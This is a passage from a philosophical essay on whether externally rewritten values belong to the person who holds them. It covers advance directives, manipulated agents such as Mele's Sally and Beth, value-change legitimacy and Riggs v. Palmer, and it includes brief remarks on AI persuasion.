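In Homer's poem, Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) wants to hear the song of the Sirens without steering towards them. He has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore anything he says until the ship has passed the Sirens. Psychiatrists call a similar arrangement a Ulysses contract. A woman with bipolar disorder might write, while she is well, that if she becomes manic her doctors should admit her to hospital and treat her, even if she refuses at the time.

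She has a better case for binding herself than the Russian does. She may know from earlier episodes how she behaves when manic. Mania impairs her judgement, and when it passes she'll probably care about the same things as before and have to pay any credit card bill she ran up. Her doctors would be protecting values she will soon hold again.

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) considers which of these facts matters most. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who thinks it wrong to accept a blood transfusion and signs a document telling his doctors not to give him one even if he asks for it. Later, he needs blood to survive.

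- If he is competent and pleads for the transfusion, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure that he'll be appalled tomorrow.
- If the accident has deranged him and he demands the transfusion, Dworkin thinks that giving it would violate his autonomy, supposing that he would recover his senses and be appalled.

He would regret the transfusion in both cases, so regret can't explain the difference. Dworkin explains it by saying that only the competent man, not the deranged one, can cancel his earlier instruction. On this view, the woman with bipolar disorder can cancel her contract whenever she is competent, but not during an episode that takes away her competence.

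It may be hard to tell when that happens. Early in an episode she may be articulate and insist that she feels well for once. If her doctors treat disagreement with the contract as proof that she is ill, she can never revoke it. The contract should therefore name signs of illness that don't depend on whether she agrees with it, such as going three nights without sleep or giving away her furniture.

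These cases differ in two ways that are easy to run together:

| Person | Is their later judgement impaired? | Will their earlier values return? |
|---|---|---|
| A woman in a manic episode | Yes | Probably |
| The Russian in middle age | No | Probably not |
| Ben, counting grass | No | Only if someone restores them |
| A person with advanced dementia | Yes | No |

Ben on Tuesday is more like the Russian than like the manic woman. If he signed an instruction on Monday to "change me back, whatever I say", we probably couldn't enforce it as a Ulysses contract, because on Tuesday he can think perfectly well and he says no. Dworkin suggests that someone may have lost the capacity for autonomy if his choices contradict each other, show no coherent character, or "perhaps" break radically with the values of his earlier life. Ben's choices are coherent but break radically with his earlier values.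 But if that break were enough to show he had lost the capacity for autonomy, we would also have to say that a stockbroker who becomes a monk can no longer make his own decisions.

### Margo

The most famous dispute about earlier instructions concerns a real woman, Margo, and an advance directive, an instruction about her future medical care, that she may never have written. Andrew Firlik, a medical student, got to know Margo when she had advanced dementia and described her as one of the happiest people he had known (Bae, 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin asks us to imagine that years earlier she had signed a directive refusing all treatment except to keep her comfortable if she developed dementia. Shelton and Geppert (2024), in *Advance directives in dementia care*, ask what her doctors should do if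 she catches a pneumonia that simple antibiotics would cure.

Dworkin thinks that autonomy favours the directive. In his view, we should respect people's decisions because they are entitled to shape their whole life, including its end, according to their own convictions. He argues that the reason can't only be that people usually know what is good for them, since we also let people smoke when they themselves think it's a mistake. Margo can no longer make decisions of this kind, so she can't cancel the one she made. Dworkin calls this right to have one's earlier decisions respected "precedent autonomy".

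He admits that the argument has harsh consequences, because it would apply even to a patient who pleaded for treatment. We might be unable to refuse her, and might have good reasons to treat her, but he thinks that treating her would violate her autonomy.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, began arguing against this approach in the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* summarises two of her objections. The first is that whoever decides for Margo can affect only what happens to her from now on, not how her past went. The second is that if identity depends on psychological connections, the woman with dementia may be a new individual, whose life the earlier one had no right to end.

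Dworkin answers the objection about the past. Some interests are in having certain experiences, and these do expire. Nobody needs to give Margo the dolls she wanted when she was five. But people also have what he calls critical interests, which are met only if the things they care about actually happen. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has an interest in its survival, and someone can preserve it for his sake even after he dies. If this is right, someone could finish Ben's boat for the sake of the man he was on Monday.

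But preserving a boat takes nothing from the dead sailor, while following Margo's directive would end a contented woman's life. Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten the death of patients who can still enjoy and take part in their lives. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, also appeals to our duties to protect people with disabilities, a group that now includes Margo, whatever she thought of it beforehand.

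Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, takes a position between theirs. She points out that autonomy, as Dworkin describes it, combines the ability to value things with the ability to work out how to act on those values. Alzheimer's disease can destroy the second ability and leave the first. A man may be too confused to telephone his daughter, arrange a visit or remember that she came yesterday, and still think it important to be close to her. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Jaworska argues that the present values of such a patient should guide his care, with other people helping him act on them.

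So Jaworska wouldn't judge Margo's case by Margo's happiness alone. We would need to find out whether Margo still values anything or only enjoys things. Her being sorry when there is no cake is little evidence either way, but if she saves a slice for her neighbour and is ashamed when she forgets, she seems to have a view about how she ought to behave.

Even if Margo can no longer value anything, her directive might not settle the question. Jaworska argues that a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, whereas survival is vital to the person who is alive now. This seems right for a happy patient with a curable infection, but it's less persuasive for one who is frightened most of the time, whose directive should probably count for much more.

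None of this gives Monday's Ben authority over Tuesday's. Dworkin lets the earlier person decide only if the later one has lost the capacity for autonomy, and Jaworska only if the later one can no longer value anything. Tuesday's Ben cares deeply about grass and organises his days around it, so he can still value things and act autonomously.

### The man who chose the psychiatric ward

In one real case, doctors could move a patient between two states of mind by adjusting a device in his brain. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease. Three years earlier, surgeons had implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small, deep brain structure involved in movement. Stimulating it electrically can relieve Parkinson's symptoms, but a systematic review, *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation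 of the subthalamic nucleus*, lists mania among the most common psychiatric problems that follow.

With the stimulation on, the man could move acceptably well and manage everyday tasks, but he was manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and wasn't competent to make decisions. A mood-stabilising drug didn't help. Adjusting the stimulation ended the mania and restored his judgement, but his Parkinson's symptoms then became so bad that he couldn't leave his bed, and his doctors found no setting that controlled both.

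He could therefore live in a nursing home with a clear mind or in a psychiatric ward with a working body. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent in that state. He chose the stimulation and the ward, and they had him legally committed, as he wished. Leentjens and colleagues don't give his reasons in their English summary, but he most likely wanted to be able to move and look after himself, even if it meant losing his judgement and his liberty.

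Both options were terrible, but he could still give valid consent, just as a patient can validly agree to a drug with awful side effects when the only alternative is death. Illness had narrowed his options, and his doctors hadn't narrowed them further to get a particular answer. They also didn't treat his consent as permission for whatever he might do to other people while manic. He went to a ward, where staff could limit the damage.

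Asking the patient while the stimulation was off and he was clear-headed was reasonable but not neutral. He would have to lie in bed if he refused, but if he agreed, he would be manic by the time he was locked in. If he then demanded to leave, the staff would have to rely on what he had said with the stimulation off, much as they would with a Ulysses contract.

Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) returned to the case in an article about brain stimulation and identity. The manic man could be described as a later self, like the Russian in middle age, except that his doctors could bring back the clear-headed patient by adjusting the device, while the Russian's wife has lost the young man for good. The doctors could ask the patient again after a month on the ward and move him to the nursing home if he had changed his mind. Ana can't check whether the Ben who consented on Monday would still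 consent unless she can temporarily restore his old values.

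## Does it matter how the new values came about?

Suppose Ben never agreed to the operation. On Tuesday he wants to count grass, wants to go on wanting it, and can find nothing wrong with it. A friend tells him that these aren't really his values. But if they aren't Ben's, it is hard to say whose they are, since Ana doesn't care about grass at all.

The friend probably means that the values came from Ana's surgery and not from anything Ben did or thought. Philosophers would ask whether Ben is autonomous, or self-governing, in having them. They disagree about whether we can tell by examining Ben as he is now or also need to know how he got that way.

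### Is it enough that he endorses them?

On the view of Harry Frankfurt, who described the unwilling addict, we only need to examine Ben as he is now. Frankfurt thought people act freely when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by, whatever their past. Mele (2025) quotes him in *Moral Responsibility* as saying that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, then for his moral responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt adds that the desire must fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's psychology. An isolated craving to kill might fail that condition in an otherwise gentle Ben, but Ana changed his values thoroughly enough to meet it.

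This fits how we normally treat people. If a woman loves the cello, we agree that the love is hers without asking how it started, even though she may have taken it up to annoy her brother.

One difficulty is that each endorsement seems to need another behind it. If Ben's desire to count is his own because he wants to have it, something must also make that second desire his own. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, reports Frankfurt's answer that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels of desire. But Ana could make Ben decisive too. Requiring all of a person's desires to fit together doesn't help either. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, points out that conditioning can produce a coherent set of desires, and that a manipulator could shape someone's entire life coherently.

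### Ann and Beth

In Alfred Mele's best-known example, Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers in the same department. Ann works twelve hours every day and loves it. Beth cares about many things more than philosophy, and after years of reflection she is happy with how she lives. Their dean wants Beth to work like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out which values make Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Neither woman knows about this. Beth now spends her days at her desk as happily as Ann does, and if either of them reflects on her way of life, she approves of it.

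Suppose two people have exactly the same values and state of mind, but one of them was brainwashed into it. Philosophers call such pairs psychological twins. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) says we want to call only the twin who wasn't brainwashed autonomous, but can't do this by looking at their present minds. Weimer rejects the objection that the brainwashed twin must have lost something, such as the ability to criticise her own values. According to Weimer, the brainwashers needn't remove that ability, because they can put the new values at the centre of her identity, so that she judges everything else by them and seldom questions them.

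Christman tried to say what sort of history a desire needs. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions, which are roughly these:

- The person didn't resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention.
- Their lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- Their reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

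Beth fails the first condition because she would have resisted the brainwashing. Ann presumably noticed that philosophy was taking up more of her time and didn't mind.

This gives the right answer only if we ask about Beth as she was when the brainwashers arrived. Afterwards she may approve of what was done to her, just as Ben approves of what was done to him. Christman raised this difficulty against a rival theory but later adopted a similar theory himself. His test is whether a person would feel alienated from a value after reflecting on it at length in light of its history. Weimer objects that the person's present mind determines the answer, so the theory will have trouble with psychological twins.

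On Mele's own account, a person doesn't possess a value autonomously if they acquired it in a way that bypassed their capacities for controlling their mental life and they are now practically unable to get rid of it. If a hypnotist gives Ben a liking for marzipan that he can drop after ten minutes' thought, the second condition isn't met. Ann may be just as unable to give up her love of philosophy as Beth is, but she came to it by using her own judgement, so the first condition isn't met.

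A good history may not be enough, though. Mele describes Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful reflection to become a heroin addict to study addiction from the inside. She later decides the experiment is too dangerous and wants to stop, but she can't. She acquired the craving autonomously, but she is no longer autonomous in having it. Weimer therefore thinks that a person must also maintain a value autonomously.

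None of these tests depends on whether the value is good. A review of Christman's later book, *The Politics of Persons*, mentions a military code of honour that demands unconditional obedience. Some philosophers think nobody can hold such a code autonomously, however carefully they have thought about it. Christman rejects theories of that kind, so on his approach we have to treat Ben's two versions alike. If the surgery makes the love of grass less than fully his own, it does the same to the desire to kill, and for the same reason.

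### Is the engineered murderer to blame?

In another of Mele's cases, the manipulated person becomes a killer. Cyr (2018) retells it in *Carving a Life from Legacy*. Sally was self-centred and somewhat cruel in high school, disliked this about herself, and spent years making herself kind. (Cyr calls her Beth, but we use Sally, the name of a similar character in Mele's 2019 book, to avoid confusing her with the philosopher.) Chuck enjoyed torturing animals as a boy, sometimes felt guilty about it, and worked just as hard to stop feeling guilty. One night, while Sally sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and gives her Chuck's. They leave her memory alone, so she is surprised to wake up wanting to kill her neighbour George. She thinks it over, decides that the desire fits her values perfectly, and kills him.

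Wenzel, in *Manipulated Agents*, a review of Mele's 2019 book of that name, describes how Mele pairs such cases with their reverse, in which manipulators make Chuck good for a day. Mele's verdicts are as follows:

| What the person does | Acting on values they have long held | Acting on values implanted overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Something terrible | Chuck is to blame | Sally isn't to blame |
| Something good | Sally deserves praise | Chuck doesn't deserve praise |

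Wenzel finds these convincing. Mele supports them with a condition that he thinks is enough to remove responsibility. In simplified form, a person isn't responsible for an act if all of these are true:

1. For years, until the manipulators intervened, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. The person was morally responsible for having those values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which the person didn't consent and for which they weren't responsible, suddenly made the act attractive to them.
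4. The new values leave the person unable to do otherwise, in the sense in which Martin Luther said he could do no other. Or the person can do otherwise, but only because of other implanted values that are nothing like the erased ones.

If Ben worked at becoming a peaceful man, he meets all four conditions on Tuesday morning, and Mele would say that he isn't to blame for the killing. If he had signed Ana's form, he wouldn't meet the third. The condition also covers only *very recent* manipulation, so it doesn't settle whether Ben would be to blame if he were still killing people ten years later, after thousands of chances to think about what he does.

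Talbert thinks we can blame someone like Sally. He discusses another of Mele's characters, a woman whom manipulators have turned into a psychological duplicate of Charles Manson, the leader of a murderous cult. Talbert follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson in treating blame as a response to the ill will or indifference that people show us in their actions. If you decide that satisfying some desire is worth an unjustified injury to me, I learn how little I matter to you, even if I know nothing about your childhood. The manipulated woman can despise her victims and act on it, so they have the usual grounds for resenting her.

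This is persuasive about George. The person murdering him holds his life in contempt, and George has no reason to care when that contempt began. Other people may react differently once they know the story. Talbert himself mentions Robert Alton Harris, a real murderer who suffered terrible abuse as a child. People who learn about the abuse often find it hard to stay simply angry at him. They don't usually conclude that he had no ill will, but they see him as a victim too.

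*Quality of will and radical value reversals* takes a more moderate view. In its example, Billy is a good father to three children, aged two, four and five. Overnight, manipulators erase the values that compete with selfishness, and in the morning he considers sneaking out to play golf all day while the children look after themselves. According to the paper, the reversal may make Billy less blameworthy, but we should explain away the intuition that it removes his blame completely.

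That seems about right for Ben too. His contempt for his victims is real, so it isn't a mistake to blame him for it. But Chuck spent years making himself into someone who could kill without qualms, and it would be unfair to treat Ben as if he had done the same.

Whether Ben is to blame is a separate question from whether his values are his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that someone could govern herself without being able to appreciate the difference between right and wrong, and so might do wrong without being to blame. If Ana has destroyed Ben's ability to recognise a moral reason, he may have that excuse whether or not his values are his own.

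None of this changes what Ben ought to do. Mele thinks Chuck deserves no credit for helping his neighbours after his operation, but they need help regardless of where his concern for them came from.

### People with no past

If a value needs the right history, what should we say about someone who has no history? Mele imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs and values, and who can give up any of them immediately. He isn't sure she is possible. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that a being who appeared this way would have no thoughts yet, because thoughts need the right causal connections to the world. But Mele thinks that if Athena is possible, she could be responsible for the first thing she does.

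Mele also describes "minutelings", which avoid Davidson's problem. Scientists grow a cloned human body, keep it unconscious for years, and then give it a copy of a real person's psychology, including what seem to be memories. It wakes up, makes one morally important decision and dies within a minute. He doesn't know whether the minuteling is responsible for that decision.

These cases explain why his condition is negative. It requires only that people lack a history like Sally's, not that they have a history of choosing or shaping their values. Suppose Ana builds a second man from scratch who is exactly like the grass-counting Ben. Neither man chose to love grass, but the operation erased Ben's love of his friends and his boat, while the new man had no earlier loves to erase. If we still think something is especially wrong with Ben's values, it must be because of what they replaced.

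Cyr defends Frankfurt by pointing out that none of us chose the character we had when we first began to act. If acting freely required control over our character, no child could act freely for the first time, and nobody could ever become free. So it must be possible to act freely from a character we didn't control, and Cyr thinks this applies to manipulated people and to artificial minds whose designers chose their characters.

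Cyr illustrates the point with Greg Egan's short story "Reasons to Be Cheerful". Brain damage has left Mark unable to enjoy anything for nearly twenty years. A doctor gives him a neural network based on the brains of 4,000 dead men, and at first he finds everybody beautiful and all music wonderful. He then gets software that lets him adjust his tastes directly, and uses it to fall in love with Julia, a customer in the bookshop where he works. She leaves because she doesn't want a relationship with 4,000 dead men. Mark decides that he isn't so different from anyone else, since everybody has to make a life out of what their ancestors passed on.

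Mark is right about this, but he agreed to the procedure, and it gave him the ability to enjoy things when he could enjoy almost nothing. The dean took from Beth a way of life that she had thought about for years. Someone could accept everything Cyr says about starting characters and still object to replacing a character that a person already has.

Even replacing a small child's values seems to matter. Mele imagines Mickey, a nice little boy just becoming old enough to bear any responsibility. Manipulators give him a little rascal's values overnight, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. The philosopher Michael McKenna has argued that similar children start with whatever values they have by dumb luck, so it doesn't matter where those values came from. Mele still thinks it would be unfair to blame Mickey, because the boy had already learned something from the results of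 his actions, and without the manipulators there was little chance that he would be nasty that morning.

The question is harder when someone interferes before a person exists. In another of Mele's examples, which Wenzel describes, a superhuman named Diana designs a zygote so that the resulting man, Ernie, will commit a certain crime thirty years later. She doesn't overwrite any earlier values, but she has planned the crime. Mele hasn't made up his mind about Ernie.

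### Three people who come to love jazz

Nora Ammann, who writes about AI and value change, asks whether a change in an agent's values was legitimate. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where people can ask whether a government came to power properly without asking whether its policies are good. She proposes a process test, which judges a change of values by how it came about and not by what the new values are.

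She compares three people who all come to love jazz:

- Daniel falls asleep at a concert that his friend loves, but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, and slowly comes to appreciate the music.
- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz. It uses psychological techniques and mind-altering substances to make its members love it too.
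- Finley has no particular opinion of jazz until a recommender system supplies a stream of videos about it. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed.

Since all three have the same new value, the value can't explain why most people object to Elsa's change but not to Daniel's. Ammann suggests that the difference is self-determination. Daniel directed his own change and could have slowed, redirected or stopped it. The cult used its methods to undermine Elsa's ability to do any of this, even if she chose to go to the first meeting.

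Finley's case is somewhere in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley didn't set out to learn about jazz either. The company probably designed the system to make money, and such systems can encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to stop and think about whether to continue. Ammann doesn't claim that her test settles such cases. She says legitimacy may come in degrees, and she wants to try the idea on parenting and education, where children have limited control over how they change.

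The change to Ben clearly fails the test, since he was asleep and the surgery was over by morning. But a change that many people would welcome fails too. Ammann says the test rules out pressing a button that would magically turn everyone in the world against war, unless the process behind the button could somehow respect each person's self-determination. She accepts this drawback because she thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse.

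One reader objected that some acceptable changes don't let a person correct course. It may be dangerous, for example, to stop in the middle of a hanging bridge. Ammann found this objection somewhat persuasive. One could reply that someone who knows she won't be able to stop can still decide for herself whether to start, which Ben did not do.

A change can also pass the process test and still produce terrible values. Suppose a young man who is curious about a violent movement reads its books for months, argues with its members and remains free to leave. By the end he wants to kill people, and he has directed the change much as Daniel did. Nobody wronged him by tampering with his mind, but that gives his new aim no moral authority. We can use the process test to judge whether Ben has a complaint against Ana, but to decide whether anyone should help him get what he now wants, we still have to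 consider what he wants.

### Changing oneself

If Daniel already cared about what jazz offers, he seems only to have found another way of getting it. If he didn't, it's hard to see why he would put in the work, and his new love of jazz looks like something that merely happened to him.

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. Either a person's new values follow from the old ones, so nothing really new has appeared, or they don't, and the person hasn't produced the change. Callard answers that people can aspire to values they don't yet have. An aspirant has an imperfect idea of a person who sees something she can't yet see, and she tries to become that person rather than designing a future self according to her present standards. She practises without knowing exactly what getting it right would be like, and sometimes pretends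 to enjoy things.

Aspiration differs from resisting pressure to change. Callard discusses an investment banker who wanted to be a clown as a teenager. His parents discouraged him, so he went into computers and then to Wall Street, and finally he left for clown school. Callard says he had very little to learn about what he wanted, because he had wanted it all along. Someone who found clowns tedious and worked for years to appreciate them would be an aspirant.

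Aspirants need teachers, friends and parents, so other people's influence doesn't disqualify a change. But Callard says that helpers typically assist with a person's own work and don't replace it. If Ben had suspected that counting grass was worthwhile, an experienced counter could have sat with him and explained what to look for, but Ana changed his values without leaving him any work to do.

On Callard's view, the aspirant's future self also has a kind of authority, because the values of the person she is trying to be are the standard for judging her present efforts. This doesn't give Tuesday's Ben authority over Monday's, as Ana might argue, because on Monday Ben wasn't trying to become him. A piano student can judge her playing by the standards of the pianist she hopes to be, but those standards don't bind her neighbour, who has never wanted to play.

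People can also use mechanical methods on themselves. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* describes Hansel, who decides that he ought to have a certain desire but can't produce it at will, so he uses conditioning to instil it. Most people would probably accept the new desire as his own, though they would object if someone else had conditioned him without his agreement. Christman argues more generally that, for any strange process, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form her choices that way. So we can't condemn Ana's operation just because it involves a scalpel.

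### When nobody uses force

Ana might be able to get the same result through conversation instead of surgery. In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) asks whether anything is wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone we disagree with. Hardly anyone thinks so, though most people object to brainwashing. He then asks what we should say if the conversation *is* the brainwashing. He thought no human could rewrite most people's goals in ten minutes of talking, but an AI might be able to, since people have fallen in love in less time.

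Suppose Ana sits down next to Ben on a park bench and talks to him. She tells no lies, and he can leave whenever he likes. By the tenth minute, he wants only to count blades of grass. He could apparently have corrected course throughout, but by the sixth minute he no longer wanted to. Armstrong warns that we can't rely on what people say they want, or even on what they say about how their wants should change. When we say that conversation is an acceptable way to change someone's values, we may be assuming that it doesn't usually have this effect.

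We could repair the process test by requiring that Ben understand how the conversation is likely to change him, and that he still be able to object using the values he started with. That excludes Ana's conversation, but it may also exclude falling in love, since hardly anyone knows in advance how it will change them.

We should also ask, as we did about teaching methods, whether Ana could as easily have talked Ben into the opposite. If she could have made him love gravel and despise grass, he wasn't responding to anything about grass. But chance decides a lot in ordinary life too. Someone who takes a different train may marry a different person, and we don't think this makes the marriage a fraud. Ana's conversation is more worrying because she knows what it will do to Ben and he doesn't, and she has picked the result for him.

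Elster's adaptive preferences, discussed in the case of the clown, show that a change in values can be suspect even when nobody planned it. A woman in a village that has never let girls study may sincerely say that she doesn't want to, because she has stopped wanting what she can't have.

She could satisfy Frankfurt's account, because she may be wholeheartedly content. She might even pass Christman's first condition if the want faded so slowly that there was nothing for her to resist. Elster contrasts this kind of fading with deliberately adjusting one's wants to fit what is possible. Callard describes couples who had always imagined a future with children and struggle through the sadness of infertility to embrace a life without them. Their circumstances also changed what they want, but they know what they have lost and have worked to care about something else.

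The village woman's contentment isn't proof that the village treats her well, but her wants still matter. Rather than ask Ana to give her a passion for algebra, it would be better to open a school and let her find out whether she wants to go.

### Implanted, or just bad?

Mele's argument depends on how we react to people like Sally. But Sally's new values are horrible as well as implanted, so if we feel that they aren't really hers, it's unclear which of these is the reason.

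People treat morality as central to who someone is. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) describe studies in which adults imagined changes to another person's traits. Participants thought the person would change most if moral traits such as empathy or criminality changed, and less if memories, preferences, perceptual abilities or personality traits such as shyness did. In related work from 2015, people associated the loss of moral faculties, but not amnesia, with a change of identity.

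The direction of the change matters too. In "Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect" (2015), Kevin Tobia told people about a railway worker who survives an iron spike through the head. In one version a kind man becomes cruel, and in the other a cruel man becomes kind. People were more inclined to say he was still the same person if he had improved. An accident caused the change in both versions, so the difference can't be due to a manipulator. Perhaps some participants meant "he isn't the same person" only as a disappointed wife might say it of a man she knows is still her husband, but people were still more likely to say it about the man who got worse.

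George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe studied the idea of a "true self" in "Value Judgments and the True Self" (2014). In their first study, people were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. The second study replicated this and found that people's own moral values influenced what they took another person's true self to be. The third found the same tendency whether a belief or a feeling was behind the behaviour. In 2018 Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported a similar pattern in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even among Americans with a low opinion of other people.

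So when people say that murder isn't what Ben *really* wants, they may be expressing their disapproval of murder. They might be much more willing to say that Chuck's operation brought out the good man in him, even though manipulators implanted his kindness, as they did Sally's cruelty.

Chandra Sripada's "What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?" (2012) reports a study in which people read stories about a manipulated man and judged how free he was. Statistical models showed that their answers depended more on whether they thought his mind was damaged than on whether they thought he lacked ultimate control over what he did. The damage that mattered was having corrupted information and acting against his deeper self. This supports the idea that people object to what manipulation does to someone, and not simply to his values having an outside cause. But if people assume that everyone's deeper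 self is good, they will think a terrible act conflicts with the man's deeper self however he came to do it.

We could separate the two explanations by giving each reader one of four stories, in which a person's kindness or cruelty either developed normally or came from an operation. If people object only to bad values, they should think Chuck's implanted kindness is as much his own as kindness that developed normally. If they object to the implanting, they should think it is less his own.

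The case of Ann and Beth is a better test than Sally's. Hardly anyone thinks working hard at philosophy is wicked, so if Beth's new devotion still seems less her own than Ann's, the reason can't be that the value is bad.

But not every implanted attitude has this effect. Mele describes Phil, a generous man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Overnight, surgeons give him the opposite belief. The next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does on Saturdays, and for once he thinks he deserves some credit. Mele doubts that most readers would deny that Phil is responsible for this good deed. Without the implanted attitudes, Phil would probably still have helped with the house, whereas Beth would have gone home at five.

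## What may the rewriter claim afterwards, and what is owed to the changed person?

Ana may still claim something on the basis of Ben's new values, whether or not they are fully his own. Suppose she now admits that what she did on Monday night was wrong, but says that Ben has these values now and that they entitle her to something. She might say that she made them, that Ben now agrees with her, or that he is happy to serve her.

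### "I made them"

People often own what they make. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke argued that we own our labour, so someone who gathers acorns in a common wood makes them hers. Ana worked hard on Ben's love of grass, and it wouldn't exist without her.

But nobody owned Locke's acorns before they were gathered, whereas Ana worked on a brain that already belonged to Ben. If a stranger breaks into your workshop and carves your oak plank into a heron, he can't charge you for the carving. It is also unclear what owning a value would mean. The owner of a bicycle can ride it, sell it and stop other people from using it. If Ana owned Ben's love of grass, she could presumably forbid him to act on it.

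Parents don't get this kind of ownership either. A couple may spend ten years and a lot of money raising a daughter who loves the violin, but they can't take her salary or stop her from giving up music for law. Locke denied that parents own their children partly because parents don't understand how a child's parts fit together, and so aren't really its makers. That reason doesn't apply to Ana, who knew exactly what she was doing. But understanding can't be what matters, because a child psychologist has no more claim to her son's values than a bus driver has to his son's.

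If anything, making someone's values seems to give the maker duties. Joe Carlsmith notes in an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* that people who create an agent may owe it resources, rights and welfare, even if it is glad to exist. On that analogy, Ana should support Ben, for example by buying his notebooks.

### "He agrees with me"

Suppose Ana had given Ben one of her own values instead. The village is about to vote on whether to sell her the common meadow. On Monday, 50 people are in favour and 51 are against, including Ben. She changes his values overnight, and on Tuesday the vote is 51 to 50 in her favour. All the voters are sincere, but hardly anyone will think she has won the meadow fairly.

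The village could throw out Ben's vote, but that would injure him again, since he has as much right to vote as his neighbours. It would be better to let him vote and bar Ana from buying the meadow. The people who wanted to sell can look for another buyer.

### The grandson who poisoned his grandfather

Courts apply a similar rule to people who try to profit from their own wrongdoing. A famous example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. Francis Palmer's 1880 will left small sums to his two daughters and most of his estate to his grandson Elmer. Two years later Palmer remarried and showed some intention of changing the will. Elmer, who was sixteen and knew what the will said, poisoned him. He was serving a sentence for second-degree murder when Palmer's daughters sued to stop him from inheriting.

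The court ruled for the aunts. Judge Earl, writing for the majority, admitted that a literal reading of New York's statutes on wills gave the property to the murderer, but he thought the legislators would obviously have made an exception if anyone had asked them about it. He cited a law in Bologna that punished whoever drew blood in the streets but didn't apply to a barber who opened a patient's vein. He also appealed to old common-law maxims that nobody may "take advantage of his own wrong" or "found any claim upon his own iniquity".

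Judge Gray dissented, and Judge Danforth joined him. Gray said he would gladly have sided with the aunts if conscience could settle the matter. But the legislature had laid down exactly how a person could revoke a will, and Palmer hadn't revoked his. By taking the farm from Elmer, the court would in effect write a new will for a dead man, in favour of people he might not have chosen. It would also add to the punishment the law had set for the murder. Earl answered that the court took nothing from Elmer and only refused to let him acquire property by his crime.

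Gray's main objection was about what judges may do under a statute, and no statute governs what Ana may claim from Ben. On the moral question, Gray seems to have agreed with Earl. Ana's position is also worse than Elmer's in one respect, because Palmer had chosen Elmer two years before the poisoning, whereas Ben had never chosen to give Ana anything. Her case is closer to one Earl mentions in passing, in which Elmer uses force, fraud or undue influence to get his grandfather to write the will. The law wouldn't have let him keep the property in that case.

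### "He is happy to help me"

Suppose that Ana made Ben want to look after her garden. He comes every morning, refuses payment and is delighted with the roses. Normally we may keep what people freely give us, but Ana created Ben's wish to help her, so we have reason to doubt that he gives his help freely.

She shouldn't simply send him home, though, because that would make him miserable, and it isn't his fault that what he wants suits her. He might be just as happy in somebody else's garden. If only hers will do, she can let him work there and give up what she gains. If he works ten hours a week and a gardener would cost £20 an hour, she should put £200 a week into an account in his name, in case he changes his mind about payment.

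Ben may have claims of his own, such as a claim that the park keeper open the gate for him. We can tell that this claim is his because he can waive it. If he decides to stay in bed, the keeper can leave the gate shut, and Ana can't insist that it be opened. Ana can pass on a message from him or drive him to the park, but so could anyone else. Even if satisfying his new wants makes his life go better, that is a reason to do things for Ben rather than for Ana.

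In a more recent New York case, a man tried to inherit his victim's money through an innocent person. New York Appellate Digest's *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit* (2014) describes how Brandon killed his mother-in-law. His wife, Deanna, took no part in the killing, and when she also died, he stood to inherit her mother's money through her estate. The court refused to let him have any of it. It noted that without the killing the money probably wouldn't have been in Deanna's estate, that little time had passed between the deaths, and that nobody had mixed the two estates' funds.

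The court didn't have to find anything wrong with Deanna's inheritance to stop Brandon from benefiting. Similarly, we can respect Ben's claims and still bar Ana from the proceeds. This supports the feeling that the botanist may take Ben's notebooks from the public bin but Ana shouldn't. The court's reasons also suggest a limit. If Ben becomes an expert on lawns and twenty years later his advice has made all the town's parks nicer, it would be silly to forbid Ana to walk in them.

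The maxim applies only when the rewriter has done something wrong. If Ben had validly agreed to the operation for a fee, Ana could keep the fee. If she had rewired a murderer because there was no other way to save his victims, she may have done nothing wrong. But she still couldn't make him do her gardening, just as a lifeguard can't demand that the people she rescues work for her.

### The Conditioners

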